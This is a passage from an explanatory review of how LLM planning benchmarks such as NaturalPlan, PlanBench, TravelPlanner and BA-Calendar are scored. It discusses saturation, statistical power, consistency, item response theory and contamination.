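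This favourable result depends on treating every pair of points as equally likely to come up. People don't pick questions that way, so their questions could be easier or harder than those about a random pair. Some points in these networks also have thousands of branches, far more than the 16 in DeepRD's largest problems.

In NaturalProofs, a collection of mathematical proofs, the median proof is about 16 lines long, and a quarter are longer than about 32. If lines are comparable to lookahead, between a quarter and a half of the proofs lie beyond the point where the models collapsed. The paper's conclusion that most real examples fall within the models' range is therefore doubtful for the proofs, though it is clearly true of the networks.

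Line count is only a rough substitute for lookahead, so Rameshkumar and colleagues also tested the models on the proofs themselves. They changed one line in each proof, for example by reversing an inequality, and asked the models to find the error. Accuracy again dropped sharply on longer proofs. The models also reported errors in some unaltered proofs, partly because the data were noisy, so these results are less clear than those on DeepRD.

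A simple calculation shows when the range of a benchmark matters in practice. Suppose a share u of the problems people have lies outside the tested range, and the test represents the rest well. The solve rate in practice then lies between

(1 − u)·S and (1 − u)·S + u

depending on whether the model solves none or all of the untested problems. With a score of 96% and u = 1%, the solve rate in practice is between 95% and 96%. With u = 25%, it could be anywhere from 72% to 97%.

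NaturalPlan's limit of ten cities per trip matters little for planning holidays, since few include more, but it matters more for arranging concert tours. The calendar task leaves out more ordinary requests, such as finding a meeting time for three people across two days. That meeting needs fewer checks than the largest ones in the test, so a model that does well on the task can probably schedule it too.

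The share u may also grow over time, because people who find that a model handles small problems reliably are likely to give it larger ones.

### Telling good models apart

A range that is too easy also makes it harder to tell which of two models is better. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger set and gives a formula for how many of them a comparison needs. If two models with true solve rates p₁ and p₂ each answer a separate sample of problems, the number needed per model is

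n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. In a sample of 50 problems, 96% and 98% differ by one answer. Telling those scores apart takes about 1,100 problems per model. NaturalPlan has enough trip problems for this but not quite enough work-meeting problems.

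Scores near the ceiling are less noisy than scores in the middle, where telling 50% from 52% would take about 9,800 problems. Models are still harder to tell apart near the ceiling because a large difference in ability produces only a small difference in score.

In the invented example, raising a model's midpoint from 14 to 15.5 cities raises its score from 96% to 98%. On a test with trips of 10 to 17 cities, the same improvement would raise the score from 55% to 68%, and about 200 problems per model would be enough to detect it. On the original range, any further improvement, whether to 30 cities or 300, can add at most two percentage points.

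Miller recommends comparing the models' answers problem by problem, which requires giving both models the same problems. Fewer problems are then needed to tell the models apart, because the same problems tend to be hard for different models. If the 98% model solves every problem that the 96% model does, about 385 problems are enough instead of 1,100.

Even very large tests can leave close rankings uncertain. In *evalci*, a paper on a software library for comparing models, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed nine models' published scores on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant after a correction for the 36 possible comparisons. Comparing the models question by question might have confirmed more of the gaps, but Chandrahas could not do this because the answers to individual questions were not public.

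More problems of the same sizes would reduce the noise but not widen the range. Another 10,000 trips of 3 to 10 cities would make it even clearer that B is better than A, but would provide no direct evidence about trips of 20 cities.

### Solving a problem once and solving it every time

A single score also hides how consistent a model is. A solve rate of 96% could mean that a model always solves 96% of the problems and never solves the rest, or that it solves each problem 96% of the time. If a problem counted as solved only when the model solved it four times in a row, the first model would still score 96%, but the second would score 85%.

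Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google benchmark of 544 questions that most people find easy. In one question, the model must count how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. The researchers collected six answers to each question from each of 18 models, then estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers.

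The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but on average they passed the 16-answer test on only 85.8% of the families. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the 16-answer test. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and 63.0%.

If every answer had the same independent chance of being right, these single-try scores would imply about 70% for Astra and 23% for Opus 5.5 on the stricter test. Both did much better because their mistakes were concentrated on certain questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

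Failing one question was a poor guide to whether a model would fail its variants. Among the 12 best models, in most families with any wrong answer, the errors came from only one question. This matters for planning benchmarks, which usually include only one version of each problem. A model that finds a meeting time for Gerald and Melissa may not find one if their appointments are listed in a different order.

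The stricter test also separates models better. The gap between Astra and Opus 5.5 grows more than fourfold, from 6.6 points to 29.4, while the uncertainty only about triples. The same approach could help a planning benchmark near its ceiling distinguish models somewhat better without new problems.

These results don't show how often models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. Also, 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and NaturalPlan contains no images. On the text-only families, the nine best models passed the stricter test 83% to 97% of the time.

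### Reporting a curve instead of an average

The simplest remedy is to report the solve rate at each problem size, as Zheng and colleagues did in 2024. For model A, this would show a decline from 99.6% at three cities to 88.1% at ten, which is a reason for caution about longer trips. Akhtar and colleagues recommend reporting separate results for subgroups of problems, with confidence intervals, so that readers don't mistake noise for progress.

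Measuring how accuracy changes with the number of cities takes more data than measuring average accuracy. If Gemini 3 Flash failed 1.6% of the trip-planning problems, it would fail only two or three out of 150, too few to show a pattern. It would fail about 26 of the full set of 1,600, and researchers could see whether most of those failures involved nine or ten cities.

Researchers can also summarise a curve by the size at which accuracy falls to 50%. In the invented example, that is 14 cities for A and 30 for B, a difference that the averages of 96% and 100% conceal. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, does this for software tasks and measures their size by how long a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls the result a "time horizon", which is unrelated to the time horizon of a scheduling problem. For a task that takes a person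 time t, METR's formula is equivalent to

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR also reports an 80% threshold. It doesn't report a 99% threshold, because that would require many more tasks and depend more on a few broken ones.

A threshold is reliable only if the test includes problems on both sides of it. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that METR needs some tasks that a model can solve and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which made it difficult to estimate an upper limit on its ability.

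In a March note on its statistical methods, METR (2026) showed how unstable the estimate for Opus 4.6 had become. The standard method gave a 50% threshold of about 12 hours. Leaving out the public tasks lowered it to about 7 hours.

In the same note, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, and the model's estimated threshold fell from 12 hours to 9. The estimate fell even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, because without failures on easy tasks the fitted curve became steeper and fell to 50% at a shorter task length. METR (2026) had already described its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated in its February 2026 progress report, and it now warns on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

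The same problem would arise if a very good model were tested on NaturalPlan's trips. Model B would probably solve all 1,600, so the midpoint of its fitted curve could be almost anywhere above ten cities. The result would support only a lower limit, such as "above 50% at every size up to ten cities".

### Dropping tests that no longer separate models

Saturated tests can also distort an average over several benchmarks. Suppose two models both score 98% on a saturated test, but one scores 20% and the other 60% on a second test. Their averages are 59% and 79%, so including the saturated test halves the gap between them and makes the weaker model look much better.

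Akhtar and colleagues suggest that benchmark makers decide in advance when to revise, expand or retire a test, for example when the leading models' scores become statistically indistinguishable. A retired test can still be used to look for faults in a new model, as NaturalPlan's trip problems were with GPT-5.4.

Models' scores on an individual problem can also vary little. A problem that every model solves doesn't help rank the models, but it helps show what they can do. A problem that every model fails may be very hard, or its reference answer may be wrong, so someone should read it before dropping it.

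### Item response theory

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each problem and the ability of each model together. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, the July 2026 paper that argues for two planning abilities, applied it to ACPBench-Hard, a set of 1,040 questions about classical planning. In the simplest version,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

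where θ is the model's ability and b is the problem's difficulty. A model has a 50% chance of solving a problem whose difficulty equals its ability and an 88% chance if its ability is two units higher. A statistical program looks for the values of θ and b that best explain which models solved which problems.

The invented trip curves are a special case of this formula, with θ = m/2 and b = n/2, in which difficulty depends only on the number of cities. Item response theory doesn't require this, so researchers could use it to identify a four-city trip that is harder than most eight-city ones. They could then look at what makes it hard, such as how tightly its dates and flights restrict the route.

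A common extension also estimates how sharply each problem separates strong models from weak ones. Kelly and colleagues used it to choose which 28 of their 136 families to publish. Models ranked almost the same on the published questions as on the full set (rank correlation 0.97).

A single ability may not be enough to explain the results. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* compared versions with one to four abilities. The version it favoured has two, and multiplies the chances of success:

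chance of success = [1 / (1 + e^−(θ₁ − b₁))] × [1 / (1 + e^−(θ₂ − b₂))]

Because the chances are multiplied, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. This version correctly predicted 86.1% of the answers held back for testing, compared with 84.7% for a version with a single ability. The gain is small, but a version in which one ability could compensate for the other was no more accurate than the single-ability version.

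The paper interprets the first ability as judging which actions are possible now and what they would change. Models did this better when they were larger or wrote out their reasoning, but they hardly improved at the second ability, working out which situations can be reached at all. A rising average score could therefore come entirely from improvement in the first ability. The study covered only open-weight models, so the pattern may not hold for the strongest models.

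The same study found that the format of a question can inflate scores. On a task about which actions can ever become possible, models scored 2.9% when they had to produce the answer themselves, about 63% on yes-or-no questions, and 66% on multiple-choice questions. Guessing would give about 50% on evenly balanced yes-or-no questions, so much of the increase on those may be luck.

Multiplying abilities may also work for NaturalPlan's trip problems, because matching the answer key requires both finding a workable route and counting flight days in the intended way. If GPT-5.4 is good at the first and bad at the second, the product of the two would explain its 5.3% much better than a low overall planning ability would.

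Item response theory can't measure the ability of a model that solves every problem, because any high enough value of θ would fit its answers. To estimate model B's ability, researchers would need to test it on trips of around 30 cities.

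## What did re-evaluations of PlanBench and TravelPlanner show?

PlanBench includes programs that generate new problems, so researchers can make harder ones to find where a model begins to fail. In October 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues extended it to test OpenAI's o1-preview, which solved nearly all of the small block-stacking problems but fewer than a quarter of the larger ones. Newer models can solve much harder problems and find valid plans of more than 200 actions. On TravelPlanner, only systems designed for the task have scored above 90%.

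### Stacking blocks under other names

PlanBench's main test set has 600 problems from Blocksworld, a block-stacking domain. Each has three to five blocks and needs a plan of 2 to 16 actions. Among language models before o1, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did best in Valmeekam and colleagues' comparison, but it solved only 62.6% of the problems. GPT-4 solved about 35%.

PlanBench also has a disguised version of the same 600 problems, called Mystery Blocksworld. It replaces the names of actions and facts with unrelated words, such as "attack" for picking up a block. The rules stay the same, so a correct plan for the ordinary problem is also correct for the disguised one once you swap the words. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, doesn't use the meanings of the words, and it solves every problem in both versions in about an eighth of a second each. No language model before o1 solved even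 5% of the disguised problems.

To test whether those models failed because they didn't know what the new words stood for, the researchers gave GPT-4 a translation of the disguised words back into the ordinary ones. It still solved only 10% of the problems. Translating adds a step where a model can make mistakes, but a model that had mastered the rules of block stacking should have recovered most of its usual score. GPT-4 probably relied heavily on familiar text about blocks.

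### What o1-preview could do in 2024

Mystery Blocksworld was already public, so o1-preview might have seen it in training. The researchers therefore made another version with random strings as names. They also generated 110 larger problems with ordinary names. The results for o1-preview were:

| Problems | Blocks | Shortest plan | Names | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 standard | 3–5 | 2–16 actions | ordinary | 97.8% |
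| 600 Mystery | 3–5 | 2–16 actions | misleading words | 52.8% |
| 600 randomised | 3–5 | 2–16 actions | random strings | 37.3% |
| 110 larger | 6–20 | 20–40 actions | ordinary | 23.6% |

The Mystery problems differ from the standard ones only in their words, so problem size can't explain the 45-point drop between them. Scores also dropped on larger problems that use ordinary words, and unfamiliar wording can't explain that drop. Both effects were large in 2024, but a single score on the standard set didn't show either of them.

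The further drop from 52.8% to 37.3% is harder to interpret. Random strings would remove any advantage from having seen the Mystery version, but the problems were also written in PDDL, the formal planning language, instead of ordinary sentences. Earlier language models did worse with PDDL, so either change could account for the 15-point drop. On 200 parcel-delivery problems, o1-preview's score fell from 94% to 52% when random strings replaced the names.

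Could the drop on larger problems come from small slips adding up over a longer plan? Suppose o1-preview had the same chance of a mistake at every action. Even if every standard problem needed only two actions and every larger one needed 40, its 97.8% would imply a score of about

0.978^(40/2) = 64%

on the larger set. It scored 23.6%, mostly from problems that needed fewer than 28 actions. So it must have made mistakes more often per action, perhaps because it had to keep track of up to 20 blocks instead of five. The larger problems had both more blocks and longer plans, so we can't tell which of the two did more damage.

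Many of o1-preview's mistakes were easy to repair. With a checking program and up to seven rounds of correction, its score on the larger problems rose to 98.2%. The smaller o1-mini's score rose from 0.9% to only 10% in four rounds.

The same method helped less on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them. One bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable, whereas a move in Blocksworld can always be undone. o1-preview solved 12.7% of 55 small Sokoban puzzles by itself and 43.6% with the checker.

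The researchers also tested graph colouring. On 220 problems from an earlier paper, o1-mini solved 96%, compared with 16% for GPT-4. On 50 new networks with 20 points each, o1-mini solved 50% and o1-preview solved 64%.

The new networks differed from the earlier ones in kind as well as size. The earlier paper had kept only planar networks, which you can draw without any links crossing. A planar network of 20 points has at most 54 links, and the new ones had around 60. The drop could therefore come from more points, more links per point, or the loss of whatever makes planar networks easier.

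### Recognising impossible problems

A good planner should detect when a goal can't be reached. Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 small Blocksworld problems impossible by adding a condition to each goal. o1-preview correctly identified 27% of them as impossible. It returned an empty plan without explanation for 19%, and a full plan that couldn't work for the other 54%.

Some of o1-preview's justifications were odd. In one case, the goal required block A to sit directly on block C. The model's plan put A on B and B on C, and its justification was that this put A on C.

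When the names were random strings, it recognised only 16% of the impossible problems. It also called 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. Earlier models rarely made this mistake because they almost never called any problem impossible.

Newer models seem far better at recognising unsolvable problems. In *TREK*, the travel test from July 2026, 267 of the 800 requests have no solution, because of the route, the budget or a place that doesn't fit the request. GPT-5.6 correctly refused 97.0% of these, but fully solved only 46.2% of the possible trips. The 97.0% isn't directly comparable with o1-preview's 27%, because the two tests differ too much.

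### Language models against planning programs

The strongest evidence of progress comes from *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), which the researchers have since updated with models from 2026. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. The problems follow the competition's range of sizes. Those in Blocksworld have up to 477 blocks, almost a hundred times as many as PlanBench's largest problem.

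Each model received the problem in PDDL, with two solved examples from other domains and a short checklist of common mistakes. The model had one attempt and no tools. A standard validation program checked every plan and accepted valid plans of any length.

Three planning programs, LAMA, Scorpion Maidu and DecStar, received the same problems, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. LAMA is the usual baseline in this research, and the other two each won a track of the 2023 competition. DecStar solved 227 problems, and the table shows how many of the 45 problems per domain the others solved. "Renamed" means that random strings replaced all the names.

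| Domain | LAMA | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 28 | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 18 | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 10 | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running an elevator) | 45 | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 34 | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
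| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 21 | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting tools) | 15 | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| Total of 360 | 204 | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than any of the planning programs, and GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, one of those programs. Among earlier models, GPT-3.5 solved none of the problems and GPT-4.1 solved 20.

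Still, the ranking depends on which domains the test includes. Gemini's lead comes from Childsnack and Spanner, where it solved 89 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 53. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do especially well in domains where the same pattern of actions repeats. Without those two domains, Scorpion Maidu would lead by 181 to 156, and it would win easily if the test were eight copies of Rovers. The results support the claim that Gemini rivals the best planners, but the claim that it plans better than they do would hold only for this mixture of domains.

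The planning programs also need far less computing power, typically seconds on one processor core, while running DeepSeek-R1 takes more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. The comparison leaves out problems that require the shortest plan, where conventional planning programs still have a clear advantage.

The models found several valid plans of more than 200 actions, including a 1,729-action plan that GPT-5 found for an elevator problem. In 2024, o1-preview rarely succeeded with plans longer than 28 actions.

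### How much do the names matter now?

Replacing the names in planning problems with random strings still lowers models' scores, but much less than it used to. On PlanBench, o1-preview solved 62% fewer problems after the replacement. On the competition domains, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer, GPT-5 26% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6% fewer. The o1-preview figure comes from different problems and a different prompt, so only the other three are directly comparable.

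Part of Gemini's small loss may come from its token limit. It wrote much longer chains of reasoning for the renamed problems and sometimes reached the limit of 65,536 tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write).

Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport despite the renaming, but never the other four domains. For example, it identified a grid with things to push as Sokoban.

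Gemini solved seven fewer problems in the four domains it didn't recognise (down from 141 to 134) and seven fewer in the ones it did (down from 104 to 97). If recognising the domain had kept the scores up, the loss should have been larger in the unrecognised domains. Recognition therefore probably doesn't explain most of the result, although there are too few problems to rule out some benefit from it.

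### Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 on PlanBench

Gemini 3 Flash has almost no room left to improve on PlanBench. La Malfa and colleagues tested it on four sets of problems: warehouse work, parcel delivery, a disguised version of parcel delivery, and Mystery Blocksworld, which is also disguised. It scored between 96.8% and 99.2% on each set, and it did no worse on the disguised sets than on ordinary parcel delivery.

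GPT-5.4 did far worse, scoring 49.3% on parcel delivery, 33.3% on Mystery Blocksworld and even lower on the other two. Its Mystery Blocksworld score is below o1-preview's from 2024.

I doubt that these scores reflect GPT-5.4's ability. It averaged 28% over the four sets, while GPT-5-mini, an older and smaller model, averaged 77% in the same paper. GPT-5 solved 205 of the much larger competition problems. In *PlanningBench* (2026), another set of generated planning problems, GPT-5.4 had the best score, 63.17%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 53.25%.

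Noise in the scoring can't explain the gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini either. The judge's scores for GPT-5.4's PlanBench plans varied by 6 to 10 points between runs, while the gap is about 70 points.

One possible explanation is that GPT-5.4 did little reasoning before it answered. Users can set how much it reasons, and *PlanningBench* reports 58.09% at the medium setting and 63.17% at the highest. A setting below medium could lower scores much more on problems that require following a long chain of actions. Running GPT-5.4 again at a high setting would test this.

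Too little reasoning probably doesn't fully explain GPT-5.4's low score on NaturalPlan's trip-planning problems, though. GPT-5-mini reasoned well enough to do well on PlanBench, but it also failed nearly all of the trip-planning problems.

### TravelPlanner from 10% to 94%

A TravelPlanner plan has to meet the conditions the traveller states, such as a budget, a type of room or a kind of food, and eight commonsense rules that the scoring program enforces but the prompt leaves out. For instance, a traveller shouldn't eat at the same restaurant twice, and must stay at least as many nights as the hotel requires. The final pass rate is the share of plans that meet every condition.

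TravelPlanner has 180 validation problems, which researchers use while developing a method, and 1,000 test problems. The model either searches the database with tools or receives all the relevant information at the start, which is easier.

When TravelPlanner appeared, GPT-4 Turbo solved 0.6% of the test problems when it had to gather information with tools, and 4.4% of the validation problems when the information was supplied. Valmeekam and colleagues later tested o1-preview with the information supplied, and it solved 10%. Ten rounds with a checking program raised that to 65%.

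A year later, *Planner-R1* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models with tools on the 1,000 test problems. OpenAI's o3 solved 11.3% and GPT-5 21.2%. These appear to be the latest strict results for leading models without a specially built system around them. Today's best models would probably score higher.

GPT-5's low score is weaker evidence about its planning ability than it seems, because the main obstacle was the unstated rules. The model met all the stated conditions in 71.1% of its plans but followed all the unstated rules in only 23.4%. Among the plans that followed the unstated rules, about nine in ten also met every stated condition.

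A competent planner should know some of these rules without being told. GPT-5 sometimes invented hotels, skipped meals or left out the journey home, which are clear mistakes. But the rule against repeating a restaurant is less obvious, because many real travellers would happily eat at a good one twice.

### Training on 180 trips

Zhu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, on 180 of the benchmark's own requests. A program scored each plan. In the version that worked best for Qwen3-8B, the reward gave credit for each condition a plan met, including conditions the prompt leaves out, so a model could learn those unstated rules by trial and error.

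The larger model went from 0.6% to 56.9% on the test set, far above GPT-5. The paper gives a breakdown for an earlier stage of training:

| Model | Followed all unstated rules | Met all stated conditions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 1.7% | 7.2% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-32B after 500 training steps | 78.5% | 55.1% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5 | 23.4% | 71.1% | 21.2% |

After a small amount of training, Qwen3-32B had a higher final pass rate than GPT-5 because it had learned the unstated rules. It was worse than GPT-5 at giving travellers what they asked for, so its higher pass rate mostly did not reflect better planning.

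### Systems built around TravelPlanner

The highest scores come from older models inside systems designed for travel planning. *TriFlow* (2025) reached 91.1% on the validation set with GPT-4o. Its system has separate stages for finding options, planning and correcting, with up to eight rounds of correction.

Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest*, reached 94.4% with the information supplied and 91.7% with tools. Their system uses models such as DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-3.5. It works in four steps:

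1. A language model lists the conditions in the request.
2. The system splits the trip into transport, lodging, meals and sights, and gives each part only the conditions that concern it.
3. It plans the four parts in parallel, with a language model proposing options at each decision.
4. It checks the combined plan against shared conditions such as the budget. If the plan fails, the system records the combination so that it won't come up again, and replans the parts concerned.

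Even this system did worse as requests got harder. With tools, it solved 98.3% of easy requests, 93.3% of medium ones and 83.3% of hard ones.

Scores like these show that people can nearly solve TravelPlanner by building a system for it, but not that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 can plan a trip. The designers know what the scoring program checks and can make their system check the same things. This may be very useful in practice, since a travel company would do the same.

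The main results for full plans are:

| Model or system | Source | Problems | Information | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Valmeekam and colleagues | 180 validation | supplied | 10% |
| o1-preview with a checker | Valmeekam and colleagues | 180 validation | supplied | 65% |
| o3 | Zhu and colleagues | 1,000 test | tools | 11.3% |
| GPT-5 | Zhu and colleagues | 1,000 test | tools | 21.2% |
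| Qwen3-32B trained on the task | Zhu and colleagues | 1,000 test | tools | 56.9% |
| GPT-4o in a travel system | *TriFlow* | 180 validation | tools | 91.1% |
| Older models in a travel system | Yuan and colleagues | 180 validation | tools | 91.7% |
| Older models in a travel system | Yuan and colleagues | 180 validation | supplied | 94.4% |

Some published scores don't belong in this table. *Mem²Evolve* (2026) reports 38.68% for GPT-5-Chat, a version of GPT-5 for ordinary conversation, and 59.25% for the same model in a system that builds its own tools. The 38.68% score doesn't correspond to a whole number of problems out of either 180 or 1,000. It may be an average over several runs or include credit for partly correct plans, which would make it much easier to reach.

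### Do the gains come from familiar problems?

Training data can help a model on a test in several ways. The data may include the test problems and their answers. It may explain how to solve problems in the domain, for example that you can solve any Blocksworld problem by putting all the blocks on the table and then building the required stacks. Or developers may have trained the model on thousands of similar problems from the same kind of generator.

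Models may have memorised answers to old public problems. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) gave nine models 93 problems from planning competitions held between 2000 and 2014. The best two, o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking, solved 63.4%. Models without reasoning training did surprisingly well on the elevator problems. Goebel and Zips suspect that these problems were in the training data, but they couldn't tell whether the models were recalling answers or reasoning.

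Their suspicion fits with GPT-4.1's result on Corrêa and colleagues' new elevator problems. GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning training, solved only 6 of 45. But the problems have up to 470 passengers, so they may just have been too big for it.

Memorised answers explain very little of the newest models' progress in classical planning, since Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems that nobody had published. Knowing the domains probably helped more. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put all the blocks on the table first, a well-known strategy. I wouldn't call that cheating, because people also learn standard methods, but it makes a high Blocksworld score weaker evidence of how well a model would plan in an unfamiliar domain.

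Training on similar problems is the hardest possibility to rule out, because it can't be detected from the answers and new problems from the same generator don't control for it. Such training is also easy to do. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), a paper on teaching models to correct themselves, used PlanBench's framework to generate 9,132 Blocksworld problems with 3 to 12 blocks, and held back 30% for testing. The paper kept only problems that needed at most 16 actions, which is also the upper limit of PlanBench's standard set. *PlanningBench* offers its generated problems for training as well as testing.

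The developers of the leading models rarely disclose their training data. Valmeekam and colleagues guessed that o1 was trained on huge numbers of generated problems with known answers. If these included Blocksworld problems, that could help explain why o1-preview did so well when the problems used ordinary names and so much worse when they used strange ones.

Zhu and colleagues trained models on TravelPlanner and also tested them on NaturalPlan. The training raised Qwen3-32B's TravelPlanner score by more than 50 points. On NaturalPlan, its trip-planning score rose from 11.3% to 19.5%, and its scores on the other two tasks rose by two to three points. Some of the gain carried over, but most of it was specific to TravelPlanner. Qwen3-8B, after longer training, did slightly worse on NaturalPlan's trip-planning task than before.

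A separate test set doesn't reveal whether a system has learned only TravelPlanner's database and unstated rules. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026), a system that divides the planning among several copies of a small model, scored 52.78% on the validation set and 52.65% on the test set. The paper interprets the similar scores as a sign that the system didn't overfit, and they are good evidence that it didn't memorise particular requests. But both sets use the same database and rules, so a system that had learned only those would also score about the same on both.

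## What do tests with more people, longer spans and more constraints find?

Models that score almost perfectly on parts of NaturalPlan make many more mistakes on wider tests. Accuracy usually falls as problems include more people, activities or conditions. But most of these tests also change the task, for example by adding time zones or shared machines, so a low score on them doesn't show that a model would fail at larger versions of NaturalPlan's own problems. BA-Calendar, a set of calendar problems, comes closest to testing this directly.

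### One meeting with up to ten people

Butt, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2024) introduced BA-Calendar in *BenchAgents* because OpenAI's o1 models had saturated NaturalPlan's calendar task. BA-Calendar has 2,000 problems, each about scheduling a single meeting for 2 to 10 people over 1 to 7 days. It varies the number of people and the number of days together, whereas none of NaturalPlan's 1,000 calendar problems has both more than two people and more than one day. Only 100 of NaturalPlan's problems involve just two people and one day, although *BenchAgents* describes most of them that way.

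It also adds conditions that NaturalPlan lacks. A meeting may have to avoid weekends or have a buffer, meaning free time for everyone before and after it. If Gerald and Melissa, from the NaturalPlan example, needed a 15-minute buffer on each side of their half-hour meeting, the 9:30 slot would no longer work, and the earliest possible start would be 11:15. A "high priority" meeting must take the first slot that meets every other condition.

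By the earlier formula, scheduling a half-hour meeting for ten people within seven eight-hour days takes at most 1,120 checks, compared with 160 for NaturalPlan's largest calendar problems. Some BA-Calendar days run from 6:00 to 20:00, which raises the maximum further. A program can still solve every problem by trying each starting time, so BA-Calendar mostly tests whether a model can read more calendars and apply more rules without making mistakes.

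In 2024, Butt and colleagues tested seven models and found that their accuracy fell steadily as the number of people or days increased. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, a Microsoft study by Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025), then ran nine models, most of them newer, five times on each problem. The reasoning models o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved at least 80%. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, which lack reasoning training, solved less than 50%. Most models met at least 70% of the individual conditions, so the weaker ones usually failed by missing a few.

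Amonkar and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini both solved all 100 of the NaturalPlan calendar problems in their sample. BA-Calendar revealed a large difference between the two models that those problems had not. R1 still did well, but o3-mini did poorly, and on simple conditions such as the length of the meeting, it often did no better than GPT-4o.

The difference may come from BA-Calendar's extra kinds of rules rather than from its having more people and days. Scoring may also contribute, because BA-Calendar enforces requests for the earliest slot and Amonkar and colleagues' checker may not have. Researchers could separate these causes by comparing the two models on only the BA-Calendar problems with no extra rules.

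### Constrainedness and lucky guesses

Balachandran and colleagues sort BA-Calendar's problems by "constrainedness", which they define as

constrainedness = 1 − (slots that work / all slots)

Gerald and Melissa can meet in 5 of 16 slots, so the problem's constrainedness, the share of slots that don't work, is 0.69. Every model did worse as constrainedness rose, and the reasoning models wrote more before answering. The decline was milder than on the study's route-planning problems, and the paper reports a remaining gap of 15 points on extremely hard problems.

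Part of this decline would occur even if models reasoned equally well on every problem. BA-Calendar accepts any slot that meets the conditions, so a model that picked a slot at random would be right 31% of the time at a constrainedness of 0.69 and 5% of the time at 0.95. This difference could explain why constrainedness appears to matter here even though each problem has only one meeting.

### Routes with up to 13 cities

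The Microsoft study also tests longer routes with the travelling salesman problem, in which a solver gets the distances between all pairs of cities and must find the shortest round trip that visits each city once. Balachandran and colleagues generated 100 problems for each size from 6 to 13 cities and found the best route for each by trying every order.

o3-mini did best with 56.4%, despite its poor results on BA-Calendar, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came second with 47.7%. All the models began to struggle after ten cities, which is also where NaturalPlan's trips stop. But the match is probably a coincidence. A NaturalPlan trip only has to be possible, and missing flights and fixed dates rule out most orders early. Here every order is possible and the solver has to find the best one. With 13 cities there are about 240 million different round trips.

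The same study varied size and tightness separately on random satisfiability problems. It used 4 to 15 variables and three ratios of clauses to variables, including the hardest ratio, about 4.26. On the hard problems, even reasoning models became much less accurate beyond ten variables. This design shows whether size or tightness causes a decline, which BA-Calendar's single measure can't show.

### A week can be easier than a day

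Longer time spans don't always make scheduling harder. *TCP* (Ding, Yan and colleagues, 2025) contains 600 problems in which two people discuss a joint project with three tasks. Half the projects take place within a day and half within a week. The model has to work out the best schedule and answer with an hour for a one-day project or a day for a week-long one.

The conditions depend on one another. One task may have to wait for another. A person may need a break after four hours of work, so the break depends on which tasks that person takes and when. The one-day problems also involve time zones. For example, someone who works from 11:00 to 19:00 in eastern Australia is available from 1:00 to 9:00 GMT.

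Four of the five reasoning models did better on the week-long problems:

| Model | One day | One week |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 76.33% | 86.44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.11% | 85.63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.33% | 78.67% |
| Qwen3 14B | 58.89% | 53.89% |
| Qwen3 8B | 21.56% | 42.67% |

The week-long problems have only seven possible answers and the one-day problems have 24, so guessing helps more with a week. A standard correction for guessing subtracts the chance score g and rescales the rest:

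corrected score = (score − g) / (1 − g)

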